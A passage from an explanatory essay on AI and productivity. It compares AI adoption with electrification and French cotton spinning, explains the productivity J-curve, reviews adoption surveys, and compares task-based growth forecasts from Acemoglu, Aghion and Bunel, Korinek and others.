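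But slow adoption cannot explain the timing by itself. Electricity's share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points between 1919 and 1929. If every newly electrified factory had immediately gained the same amount, productivity would have grown at a similar pace in both decades. Instead, output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year in the first and 5.6% in the second. The spread of unit drive and new factory buildings in the 1920s may explain the difference, as may the end of mass immigration, which David and Wright also emphasise. David's argument therefore still holds for the 1920s surge, but the newer studies weaken the claim that firms had to wait decades for any substantial benefit.

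### Learning by trial and error

Old equipment cannot explain delays in an industry where everyone is building new plants. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studies one such industry, mechanised cotton spinning in France. People had spun cotton at home, but the new machines required factories. French suppliers sold the machines, but there was no standard knowledge of how to lay out a mill or manage its workers.

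The productivity of mechanised mills rose by 82% between 1806 and 1840, a gain that came after adoption. In the early years, some mills were far less productive than others. Their owners seem to have chosen the number of floors and the shape of the building almost at random. Designs later converged, but few of the worst mills improved. Most of the productivity growth came from those mills closing and better-designed ones taking their place.

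The size of cotton's increase is weak evidence on its own, because productivity also rose by 68% in metallurgy and 33% in paper milling, where firms had organised production in plants for centuries. The stronger evidence is that productivity in those two industries rose among good and bad plants alike, whereas cotton no longer had any plants at the bottom of its earlier productivity range. Early cotton mills were also more productive if they were near good mills, as one would expect if owners copied their neighbours.

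Juhász and colleagues also tried to separate learning to run the machines from learning to organise a factory. Later entrants were more productive than older mills, even after allowing for their newer equipment, although the older mills had more experience with the machines. Later entrants could start with a better factory design, while older mills were stuck with their buildings.

### The productivity J-curve

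Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. Measured productivity dips below true productivity and later rises above it, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Syverson explains the mechanism in the Economic Innovation Group paper. If a firm pays its employees to put up an office building, accountants count the building as output. If it pays them to redesign how the firm works, accountants count the wages as a cost but do not count the new design as output, although it too will be useful for years.

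A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and no other costs. Each employee costs $100,000 a year and makes goods worth $100,000. For two years, the firm takes ten people off production to reorganise its work around AI. They then return to their old jobs, and annual sales rise to $10.8 million. The new way of working cost $2 million to develop. If an asset of that kind must earn 15% a year to cover interest and wear, this one must earn $0.3 million a year.

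| | Before | Each year of reorganising | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10m | $9m | $10.8m |
| Value of new processes built | – | $1m | – |
| Wages | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Yearly cost of using the new processes | – | – | $0.3m |
| Measured productivity (sales ÷ wages) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| True productivity (all output ÷ all inputs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

During the reorganisation, measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm is producing as much value as before. Afterwards the firm uses an asset that does not appear in its accounts, so the statistics omit an input. Measured productivity then rises by 20% from its low point, about four times the true gain of 5%.

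The two errors can also cancel out. If the firm kept ten people on reorganisation permanently, its stock of new processes would grow until using them cost $1 million a year, as much as it spent on new ones. Measured and true productivity would then be almost the same. The distortion is therefore largest when a new technology suddenly increases this kind of investment, or when that investment falls.

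Syverson reports that for other technologies the cumulative error could reach 10% or more. A 10% error accumulated over fifteen years would understate annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the rise in American productivity growth since mid-2022.

### Can weak statistics count against AI?

If the J-curve is used to treat strong productivity growth as evidence that AI is working and weak growth as evidence that firms are still investing in it, no growth figure could count against AI. Syverson argues that even persistently slow measured growth would not rule out an effect from AI. That is right as a warning about measurement, but growth would also be slow if AI were having no effect.

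Syverson's own comparison of American sectors illustrates the problem. Compared with the years before the pandemic, contributions to productivity growth tended to rise more in sectors where more firms had adopted AI by 2025. The relationship is weak enough to be due to chance, though it more than doubles in strength when retail is excluded, where productivity accelerated despite little use of AI. A strong positive result would have suggested that AI was already raising productivity, but a negative one would not have refuted the J-curve, which implies that heavy users could look worse at first.

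A better test is to look for the investment itself, which would have to be large. Uncounted investment hides one percentage point of growth in a year only if it rises by about 1% of output. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, that is $300 billion, or the full-time work of three million people who each cost $100,000. To hide another point the following year, firms would have to assign roughly three million more people to this work. Surveys of how employees spend their time ought to detect changes that large. If they found little extra training or redesign, the J-curve could not explain weak growth.

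Researchers could also track individual firms. If the J-curve applies, those that spend the most on reorganisation should fall behind similar firms at first and later overtake them. If AI resembles French cotton spinning, the gap between the best and worst adopters should also be unusually wide in the early years, then narrow as weak firms close. Growth should eventually surge too, so the J-curve would be hard to take seriously as an explanation if firms began to reorganise around AI in large numbers in 2023 and measured growth was still ordinary in the early 2040s.

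David thought the history of electricity could show that it was too early to give up on computers, but not that a surge was bound to follow, since firms might spend heavily on methods that turn out to be dead ends. He also found that computers' share of equipment services had grown by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, almost exactly the rate for electric motors on the factory floor between 1899 and 1914, but warned that such matches are probably coincidences.

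### Which causes apply to AI

Old equipment should delay AI less than it delayed electricity. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need, and a firm can rent access to a model without rebuilding its premises. But firms also have old software. David describes how many personal computers of the 1980s ended up as terminals for companies' existing mainframes, using only a fraction of their abilities, much as the first factory motors turned the old shafts. An AI system that has to work through software designed for human clerks is in a similar position. A bank will keep a system that works until a new one is cheaper, including the cost of switching, for the same reason that factory owners kept old plants running.

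Cost is an even weaker reason to expect a long delay. It took decades for electricity prices to fall as fast as 10% a year, whereas the cost of training a comparable AI model fell by roughly 65% a year through 2024, by Baily and colleagues' figures. But falling prices may not bring the main gains much sooner. Power was such a small part of a manufacturer's costs that making it cheaper mattered less than rearranging the factory, and the same may be true of AI in firms whose main cost is people.

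People can use AI without learning to program, as McAfee says, while few factory owners could have installed a motor without an engineer. But the manufacturers who needed Detroit Edison's help had to learn where motors would be useful as well as how to run them. Similarly, an office worker who can write a clear request to an AI may still not know which answers to trust or which parts of a job to hand over.

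Of the causes of delay, the need to reorganise work is the most likely to apply to AI, as Daly's example of banks that use AI to check loan documents suggests. Trying out a new way of working costs less than building a new cotton mill, so firms should be able to experiment more quickly, but they may find it harder to tell which experiments have succeeded. A machine shop could count what it made before and after installing motors. Other work is harder to judge, and David gives the business letter as an example. Personal computers made letters look better, but formatting, technical support and file storage took time, and few companies measured whether a letter had become cheaper to produce. The same could happen with AI if employees use it to write longer reports that colleagues then have to check.

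Law could delay AI more than it delayed factory motors. A manufacturer could rearrange its machines without a regulator's approval, but a hospital or bank often cannot hand a decision to AI without settling who is responsible for mistakes. Legal change can also speed up a technology, as it did with the American utilities. How long any legal delay to AI lasts depends on political decisions, which cannot be predicted from the history of electricity.

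Old equipment and high costs held electricity back for much of its first forty years, and both matter less for AI. Anyone who applies the full forty-year lag to AI therefore assumes that reorganisation and law will add enough delay to offset the time saved.

### Could AI do its own reorganising?

Some people who accept Hanson's account of earlier technologies still expect AI to spread faster, because it could do much of the reorganising itself. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might study how a firm works, propose a better arrangement, write the software and train the staff. If so, reorganisation, the main cause of past delays, would take less time as AI improved.

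Hanson denies this. He thinks AI is nowhere near capable of such work and unlikely to become so soon, but he gives no detailed argument. The denial also makes his forecast depend on AI's technical limits, which his main argument sets aside.

The French cotton industry supports the more optimistic view. Mill owners lacked a good design and found one only after decades of costly failures. An adviser who worked out the best layout in 1806, or spread what the owners of the best mills already knew, might have saved much of that time.

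Electrification suggests a smaller benefit. Manufacturers had good advice on unit drive two decades before most of them used it. They lacked cheap power from utilities, machine tools built for motors, and a reason to scrap working plants. A better design would not have provided any of these.

Suppose a firm needs ten years to reorganise: three to design and test a new way of working, and seven to replace old systems, retrain staff, renegotiate contracts and win approval from regulators. AI that did the design and testing ten times as fast would cut the total only to 7.3 years. If it also halved the time for everything else, the total would fall to 3.8 years. The disagreement over how much AI could shorten the delay is therefore partly about AI's abilities and partly about how much of the delay consists of work AI could do.

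New firms could avoid much of the seven years because they have no old systems to replace. In the French cotton industry, new mills accounted for most of the rise in productivity, while the worst of the old ones closed. AI might make such firms easier to start, even if established companies never let it redesign them. The gains would then spread through the wider economy only as new firms won customers from old ones.

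## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), who work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, call the speed of AI adoption "unprecedented". Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, think AI may be spreading more slowly than the personal computer did. Both groups cite the same survey, but Appel and colleagues count the people who use AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to count the hours people spend using it.

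### The S-shaped curve

Most technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of their use over time looks like a stretched S. One explanation is that people learn about a technology from its users, who are few at first. Adoption slows again when there are few people left to persuade. Another explanation is that some people benefit from the technology more than others. Those with the most to gain adopt it first. As it gets cheaper and better, it becomes worthwhile for the large group in the middle, and finally for those with the least to gain, such as a factory owner whose steam plant still works.

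Economists often describe this path with the logistic formula:

share using the technology in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling the share approaches, m is the year the share reaches half of K, e is about 2.718, and r sets how fast the share rises. If K is 100%, the share takes about 4.4 ÷ r years to climb from 10% to 90%.

| Speed (r) | Years from 10% to 90% | Fastest rise in a year |
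|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 31 | 3.5 percentage points |
| 0.4 | 11 | 10 percentage points |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 25 percentage points |

The top row roughly matches the speed at which the electric motor spread. Its share of factory power rose from 5% in 1899 to 78% in 1929, by Devine's figures.

### Users, work and reorganisation

Adoption surveys can measure very different things. The loosest measure is the share of people or firms that have ever used a technology. Before 2026, Pew Research Center asked whether people had "ever used" an AI chatbot (Pew Research Center, 2026), so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 would answer yes. A stricter measure is the share of work done with the technology, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI. The hardest measure to collect is how far firms have reorganised around the technology.

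Measures of how far a technology has spread can differ widely. At the Taftville textile mill, an electric motor turned the old shafts, so electricity did much of the work even though the mill had hardly reorganised. Devine's figures on motors measure the share of work done by electricity. Most headlines about AI report the share of users, which is nearly always higher than the share of work done with it.

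### How fast earlier technologies spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimates the time between invention and adoption for 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. The lag averaged 45 years but was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

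AI seems to fit both findings. By August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, Appel and colleagues found people using Claude in more than 150 countries. But use per working-age person was seven times the world average in Israel, about a quarter of the average in India and a fifth in Nigeria.

A technology can spread slowly within a country even after a short lag. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) points out that an American factory installed the first industrial robot in 1961, yet only 12% of the country's manufacturing plants used robots sixty years later. The personal computer and the internet spread much faster. The first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981, and Appel and colleagues report that most American homes had a personal computer about 20 years later.

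In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. They found that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet took about five years to reach a similar level, and the personal computer took about 12. After 20 years, the internet had reached 75% and the personal computer 66%.

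### How many people use AI

AI has kept its lead since then. Quality Digest, reporting on the team's November 2025 update, puts AI far ahead of where the other two were three years after launch. The current series, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, shows use rising from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. AI has therefore come close in three and a half years to the level that the personal computer reached in 20. (The series now gives a figure for 2024 about five points higher than the one the team first published, so small differences between surveys should not carry much weight.)

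The recent rise in AI adoption implies a logistic growth rate (r) of about 0.4, nearly three times that of the electric motor. But a logistic curve with that growth rate would put adoption at 10% in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. AI must therefore have spread much faster in its first two years than it has since.

The lead is smaller at work, where Bick and colleagues originally found that AI was spreading only about as fast as the personal computer had. Work use has since picked up, rising from 33% of workers to 37% in the year to August 2025, then to 45% by May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the team's latest results. A February 2026 Gallup poll found a slightly higher rate, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals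 and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that a third survey recently found a fall in work use.

People could also start using AI more easily than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer was expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot at almost no cost. Early computer buyers had to expect enough use to justify the price, whereas people can try a chatbot out of curiosity on a phone or computer they already own.

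### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI use vary much more for firms than for individuals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms were using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 69% from a survey of senior executives in four countries at about the same time.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Answering yes |
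|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Second quarter of 2026 | About 5,000 Americans aged 18–64 | Do you use generative AI, for your job or outside it? | 61.8% |
| Gallup, via Tech Newsday | February 2026 | 23,717 employed Americans | Whether they use AI at work | 50% |
| Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | About 117,000 American firms | Whether the firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
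| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Whether the firm currently uses any of several kinds of AI | 69% |

The gap is even wider in the United States, where NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts the executives' figure at 78%. This is partly because most firms are tiny, while most people work for larger ones. TechInformed, describing a Federal Reserve comparison of the surveys, treats the 78% as the share of the labour force working at firms that use AI. The comparable Census figure is 32%, not 18%.

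That still leaves a large difference. Executives may count an employee's occasional use of a chatbot, while someone answering the Census Bureau's survey may count only what the firm has formally adopted. Bonney and colleagues find evidence that this distinction matters, since workers sometimes use AI at firms that report no use of it in any business function. The Federal Reserve comparison adds that respondents may want to appear up to date. Neither source is clearly better. The Census Bureau reaches far more firms, but only about 10% of those it contacts reply. Yotzov and colleagues have a smaller sample, but central banks or a university run their four surveys and mostly verify who is answering.

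Changes in survey wording can also look like changes in adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the share answering yes had grown by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year, which implies a level a little under 10%. The Bureau then began to ask about "any of its business functions", and the share at the end of 2025 was about 18%. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to nearly double within a few months. Under the new wording, the share has risen slowly, to 19.8% in early May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

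Executives do not expect many more firms to start using AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 75% thought their firms would be using it within three years, only slightly more than the 69% already doing so. A newer round, covering seven countries between May and July 2026, gave a similar result, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that firms in most of those countries expected their use of generative AI to fall. If the executives are right, the share of firms using AI is already near its ceiling, and any large further effect will have to come from current users making more use of it.

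### How many hours of work involve AI

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that many people can use a technology without using it much. They noted that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They argued that AI might well be spreading more slowly than the personal computer did when measured by hours of use.

Later data also suggest that AI is used for a small share of working hours. Bick and colleagues raised their range to 1 to 7% of working hours in a revision of their paper, and they now collect a direct estimate every quarter. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that AI assisted 4.1% of working hours in late 2024 and 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. In the Gallup poll, half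 of workers used AI but only 13% did so every day.

In the same data, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in late 2024 to 39.2% in mid-2026. Dividing assisted hours by users suggests that a typical user had AI's help for about 15% of working hours at the start and 16% at the end, assuming that users and non-users work similar hours. About three quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users, and the rest from people using AI more.

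Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found a similar pattern in individual tasks. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which they performed and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate above 50%, and none exceeded 70%. Adoption among medical secretaries, whose work involves private records, was 16.8%, although a common measure of what AI could do in each occupation predicted 61%.

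Some evidence also suggests that people will use AI for more things over time. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and people in jobs well suited to it were more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues infer that learning to use AI takes effort at first, and that people then apply it to other things. But enthusiasts may have started earlier, which would explain part of the pattern without any learning.

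Working hours allow a fairer comparison with the electric motor than the number of users does. The share of working hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If the ceiling is 100%, that implies a growth rate r of about 0.26, nearly twice the motor's. At that rate, AI would assist half of all working hours by about 2036. Electric motors went from 5% of factory power in 1899 to half in about 1918.

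However, two observations are not enough to show where AI's share of working hours will level off. If people only ever find AI useful for 20% of their working hours, a curve through the same two points would nearly level off by 2036, at about 19%. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the personal computer also remains unresolved, because settling it would require similar figures for the hours people spent on computers in the early 1980s.

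### How firms use AI

There is less evidence on whether firms have reorganised around AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, business strategy, or information technology. Two thirds used it only to help workers with existing tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

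AI companies' own records show faster change. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had signed up by June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold, so existing customers were using it much more.

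This is consistent with the slow growth in hours per user, because an organisation can produce more text by giving more employees access. Longer answers also add to the total, even if nobody does more work with them. American public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise are also larger than the rest and spend more on research, so they are not typical. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, caution that adoption does not mean effective deployment.

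Appel and colleagues measured how often people delegate a complete task to Claude with little discussion. Users did so in 27% of conversations sampled in December 2024 and January 2025, and in 39% by August 2025. Some of the increase came from a change in the AI model that classified the conversations, but the increase was still large when the researchers applied the older classifier to the new data. New kinds of users may also account for part of it. Where firms connected their own software directly to Claude, 77% of uses were automated, compared with about half in ordinary chats.

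Delegation of this kind makes surveys of working hours a less reliable measure of AI's spread. If a firm's software sends 10,000 invoices to an AI model overnight, no employee spends those hours using AI, so a survey of workers will miss most of that use. The 6.3% figure could understate AI's share of work, and the gap could grow as firms hand over longer tasks.

Conversation records are also limited, because a company can usually see what a user typed but not what job the user does. Bick and colleagues note that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data were classed as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list editing as a separate task. Most of the other users were probably editing as part of a broader task, such as work on a legal filing or a research report. The records are better at showing how people work with AI than which parts of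 the economy are changing.

### What fast adoption implies about the delay

The speed of adoption matters most if productivity rises soon after firms start using a technology, as Fiszbein and colleagues found for electricity. Most of the delay before national productivity rises is then the time the technology takes to spread. Motors supplied half of factory power about 36 years after Edison began selling electricity, and manufacturing productivity surged soon afterwards. On the faster of the two curves above, AI would assist half of working hours about 14 years after ChatGPT's release. That would be much sooner than one would expect from Hanson's argument, but later than McAfee's forecast of transformative effects this decade. On the same curve, AI would assist only about 15% of working hours at the end of 2029.

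Fast adoption is much less informative if the delay comes mainly from reorganisation, as it did in French cotton spinning. Appel and colleagues see signs of a similar obstacle for AI. Claude needs the right background information to do complex work, and in some firms that information is scattered across old systems or has never been written down. Signing up for a chatbot doesn't fix this, so these firms may first have to modernise their data and change how they work.

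The speed of adoption also doesn't indicate how large the economic gain will be. For example, a chatbot that everyone used only to polish emails would spread quickly without adding much to the economy.

Changes within firms that already use AI would be better evidence of a short delay than a further rise in the number of users. Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, report that the Census Bureau's latest supplement asked firms about training, changes to workflow and investment in new technology. If the Bureau repeats these questions, economists could see whether firms that began with one or two uses of AI later redesigned their work.

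## How large AI's productivity gain is likely to be, and what the statistics show

To forecast AI's effect on productivity, economists have to estimate how much AI saves as well as how widely people use it, because people can adopt a technology quickly and gain little from it. Bontadini and colleagues cite a review in which forecasts of AI's boost to labour productivity growth over the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, output per hour would be about 1% higher than without AI at the low end of that range and about 40% higher at the high end.

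Most of these forecasts are task-based. The forecaster divides the economy's work into tasks, estimates how many of them AI will affect, and multiplies that number by the average saving on each.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The lowest figure comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole. If an activity makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. If the changes are small, the forecaster does not need to model the rest of the economy.

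The calculation multiplies four numbers, as Aghion and Bunel (2024) explain in *AI and Growth*:

1. Tasks exposed to AI produce 19.9% of GDP. The figure comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who asked where language models could significantly reduce the time that tasks take.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks. Svanberg and colleagues estimated this share in 2024 for computer vision, which is software that interprets images.
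3. AI will cut the labour cost of the affected tasks by 27%. This is the average gain in two studies, one of customer-service staff (14%) and one of analysts (40%).
4. Labour accounts for 57% of the value of the exposed work.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = about 0.007

The first two numbers imply that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's work, and the last two that this work will become about 15% cheaper. Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Labour productivity eventually rises by more, because firms that become more productive also invest more. Dividing the 0.07 points by labour's share of income gives the 0.12 points at the bottom of the range.

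Acemoglu has not raised his estimate of AI's productivity gain as AI has improved. Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* profile *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports it as roughly 0.55% over the next decade. One reason for an estimate below 0.7% is that the early experiments covered what Acemoglu calls "easy to learn" tasks, and AI may save less on work where it is harder to tell a good result from a bad one.

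### Aghion and Bunel's two estimates

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, two French economists, made one forecast by analogy with past technologies and another with Acemoglu's own formula.

European labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 and by 3.1% in 1921–32, once electricity had spread. If AI has the same effect, annual growth will rise by 1.3 percentage points. American productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–95 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, so a repeat of the computing boom would add 0.8 points. Aghion and Bunel count AI's lag from the 1990s, when machine learning began to displace hand-written rules. If the lag is thirty years, as it was for electricity, the gains would come in the 2020s.

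This method credits each technology with all of the acceleration that accompanied it. David and Wright's work on American factories suggests that this overstates the technology's effect, because the end of mass immigration also contributed to the surge of the 1920s. The method also measures growth only up to its peak. Growth later fell to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in the United States, both below their starting rates. The Depression and the financial crisis explain some of the decline, but Aghion and Bunel also expect AI's boost to end once the whole economy has adopted it.

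For the task-based estimate, they keep Acemoglu's formula and change three of the four inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

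Their result is nearly ten times Acemoglu's. Exposure alone triples the gain, profitability roughly doubles it, and the larger saving adds about half again.

Aghion and Bunel's change to the exposure figure affects their estimate most and has the weakest support. Their 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who judged exposure by the abilities that jobs require. Two studies of individual tasks put the share below 20%. Aghion and Bunel also concede that the 60% is not a share of GDP, though they expect the GDP share to be similar. If they had kept Acemoglu's exposure figure and made only their other two changes, the estimated gain would be only 0.23 percentage points a year.

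Aghion and Bunel's case on profitability is much stronger. Acemoglu's figure of 23% for the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate reflects costs in 2024, so applying it to a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper in that time. Svanberg and colleagues projected that the profitable share would reach about 80% within ten years if costs halved every year. Aghion and Bunel assume that costs fall by 22% a year, in line with past declines in the price of computing, which gives about 50%.

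The disagreement over savings is partly about which experimental results to trust. Aghion and Bunel include a trial in which programmers worked 56% faster. Acemoglu leaves it out because the task was so narrow. For customer-service staff, Aghion and Bunel use the gain measured after three months, about 25%, rather than the 14% measured in the first month.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) apply the task method to each of 65 American industries and then combine the results. They find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth, mostly through knowledge-intensive services. An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, put its main estimates at 0.25 to 0.6 points.

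Some recent forecasts are lower. The economist Tom Cunningham's list of forecasts, tecunningham (2025), includes one of only about 0.15 points a year, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model in September 2025. It also quotes a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of just under 1.5 points a year for ten years, but only after most businesses had adopted AI.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Each path depends mainly on three numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, and how much more productive AI makes people who use it.

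| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.25–0.4% | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

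(The productivity figure for mid-2026 is a rough calculation from the starting values above it. The model assumes GDP growth of 2% a year without AI.)

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 1.4% in mid-2026 and reaches 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030, depending on the scenario. Because the three inputs are multiplied, moderate differences in each produce very different totals. The extreme scenario has 2.5 times as many affected tasks as the modest one, three times the frequency of use, and a much larger gain per use, so its effect on productivity is nearly twenty times as large.

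Bontadini and colleagues connect task-based estimates to growth accounting. The most common measure of exposure to AI counts tasks that would take half as long with extra software built on a language model. Software is a kind of capital, so if firms buy that software, the time saved will appear in the national accounts as more software capital per hour of work. Bontadini and colleagues therefore estimate how much AI could speed up progress in the part of the economy that produces software, research, designs and marketing.

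Their formula is:

extra labour productivity growth = productivity advantage × (output share + income share ÷ labour's share)

The productivity advantage is how much faster total factor productivity grows in this knowledge-producing sector than elsewhere because of AI. The output share is the sector's share of GDP. The second part of the bracket covers firms throughout the economy that buy more of the sector's products as they become cheaper. For the United States, Bontadini and colleagues assume an advantage of 2.5 points, output and income shares of 15%, and a labour share of 60%:

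2.5 × (0.15 + 0.15 ÷ 0.60) = 1.0 point a year

For Europe they assume an advantage of 1 point and shares of 10%, which gives about 0.3.

The result depends heavily on the 2.5 figure. Total factor productivity in the American software industry grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster than in business as a whole in 2012–17, and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the 2.6-point increase in software's lead to AI. But most of the later period came before ChatGPT's release, and cloud computing or other advances may have contributed. The researchers also apply the advantage seen in software to marketing, design and research, where AI may help less.

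This table brings the forecasts together, in percentage points of annual growth.

| Forecast | Basis | Total factor productivity | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Penn Wharton, via tecunningham | Tasks | 0.15 | – |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | Tasks, by industry | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Tasks | 0.68 (0.07–1.24) | – |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Tasks, by industry | Up to 0.9 | – |
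| Aghion and Bunel | Electricity and computing | – | 0.8–1.3 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Growth accounting | – | Up to 1.0 (US), 0.3 (Europe) |
| Goldman Sachs, via tecunningham | Tasks | – | Just under 1.5 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Scenario for 2030 | 0.2 | – |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Scenario for 2030 | 1.3 | – |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Scenario for 2030 | 6.3 | – |

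Apart from the extreme scenario, every estimate in the table is close to or below the 1 to 1.5 points that Syverson attributes to past booms. Economists who estimate AI's gains from tasks rather than history therefore reach much the same conclusion as those who treat AI as another general-purpose technology. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task method leaves out most of the ways AI could differ from earlier technologies.

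### What the task method leaves out

Task-based estimates measure how much cheaper existing work becomes, so they include the saving when an architect uses AI to draw the same plans in less time. They miss most of the benefit when a company uses AI to offer private tutoring to families who could never afford a tutor, because nobody was doing that work before.

This omission may be large. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that the gains from AI seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. But the executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure, so the executives' account of where the gains came from may also be unreliable.

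The formula also omits new kinds of work. An estimate of computers' effect made in 1980, based on the tasks of that year, would have missed web design. Korinek and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that new tasks for people appeared about as fast as existing ones were automated between 1947 and 1987, and at about half that rate over the next thirty years.

Faster research is the most important omission from these estimates for anyone who expects AI to keep raising productivity. Hulten's theorem gives only a one-time rise in the level of productivity, like the one from the light bulb, however large the inputs are. Aghion and Bunel leave research out and say their estimate may therefore be too low. Korinek and colleagues include it, but in their model it adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, partly because research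 still depends on physical work. They consider this a lower bound because their model leaves out some ways better research could speed up automation.

Some omissions make the estimates too high. Aghion and Bunel warn that the few large companies that control the data and computing power AI needs could keep out new competitors. They suggest that similar dominance helped to end the computing boom. Hulten's theorem is also reliable only for small changes, such as Acemoglu's 0.7%, and is much less reliable for an economy in which AI does a third of all work.

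### Inputs that are out of date

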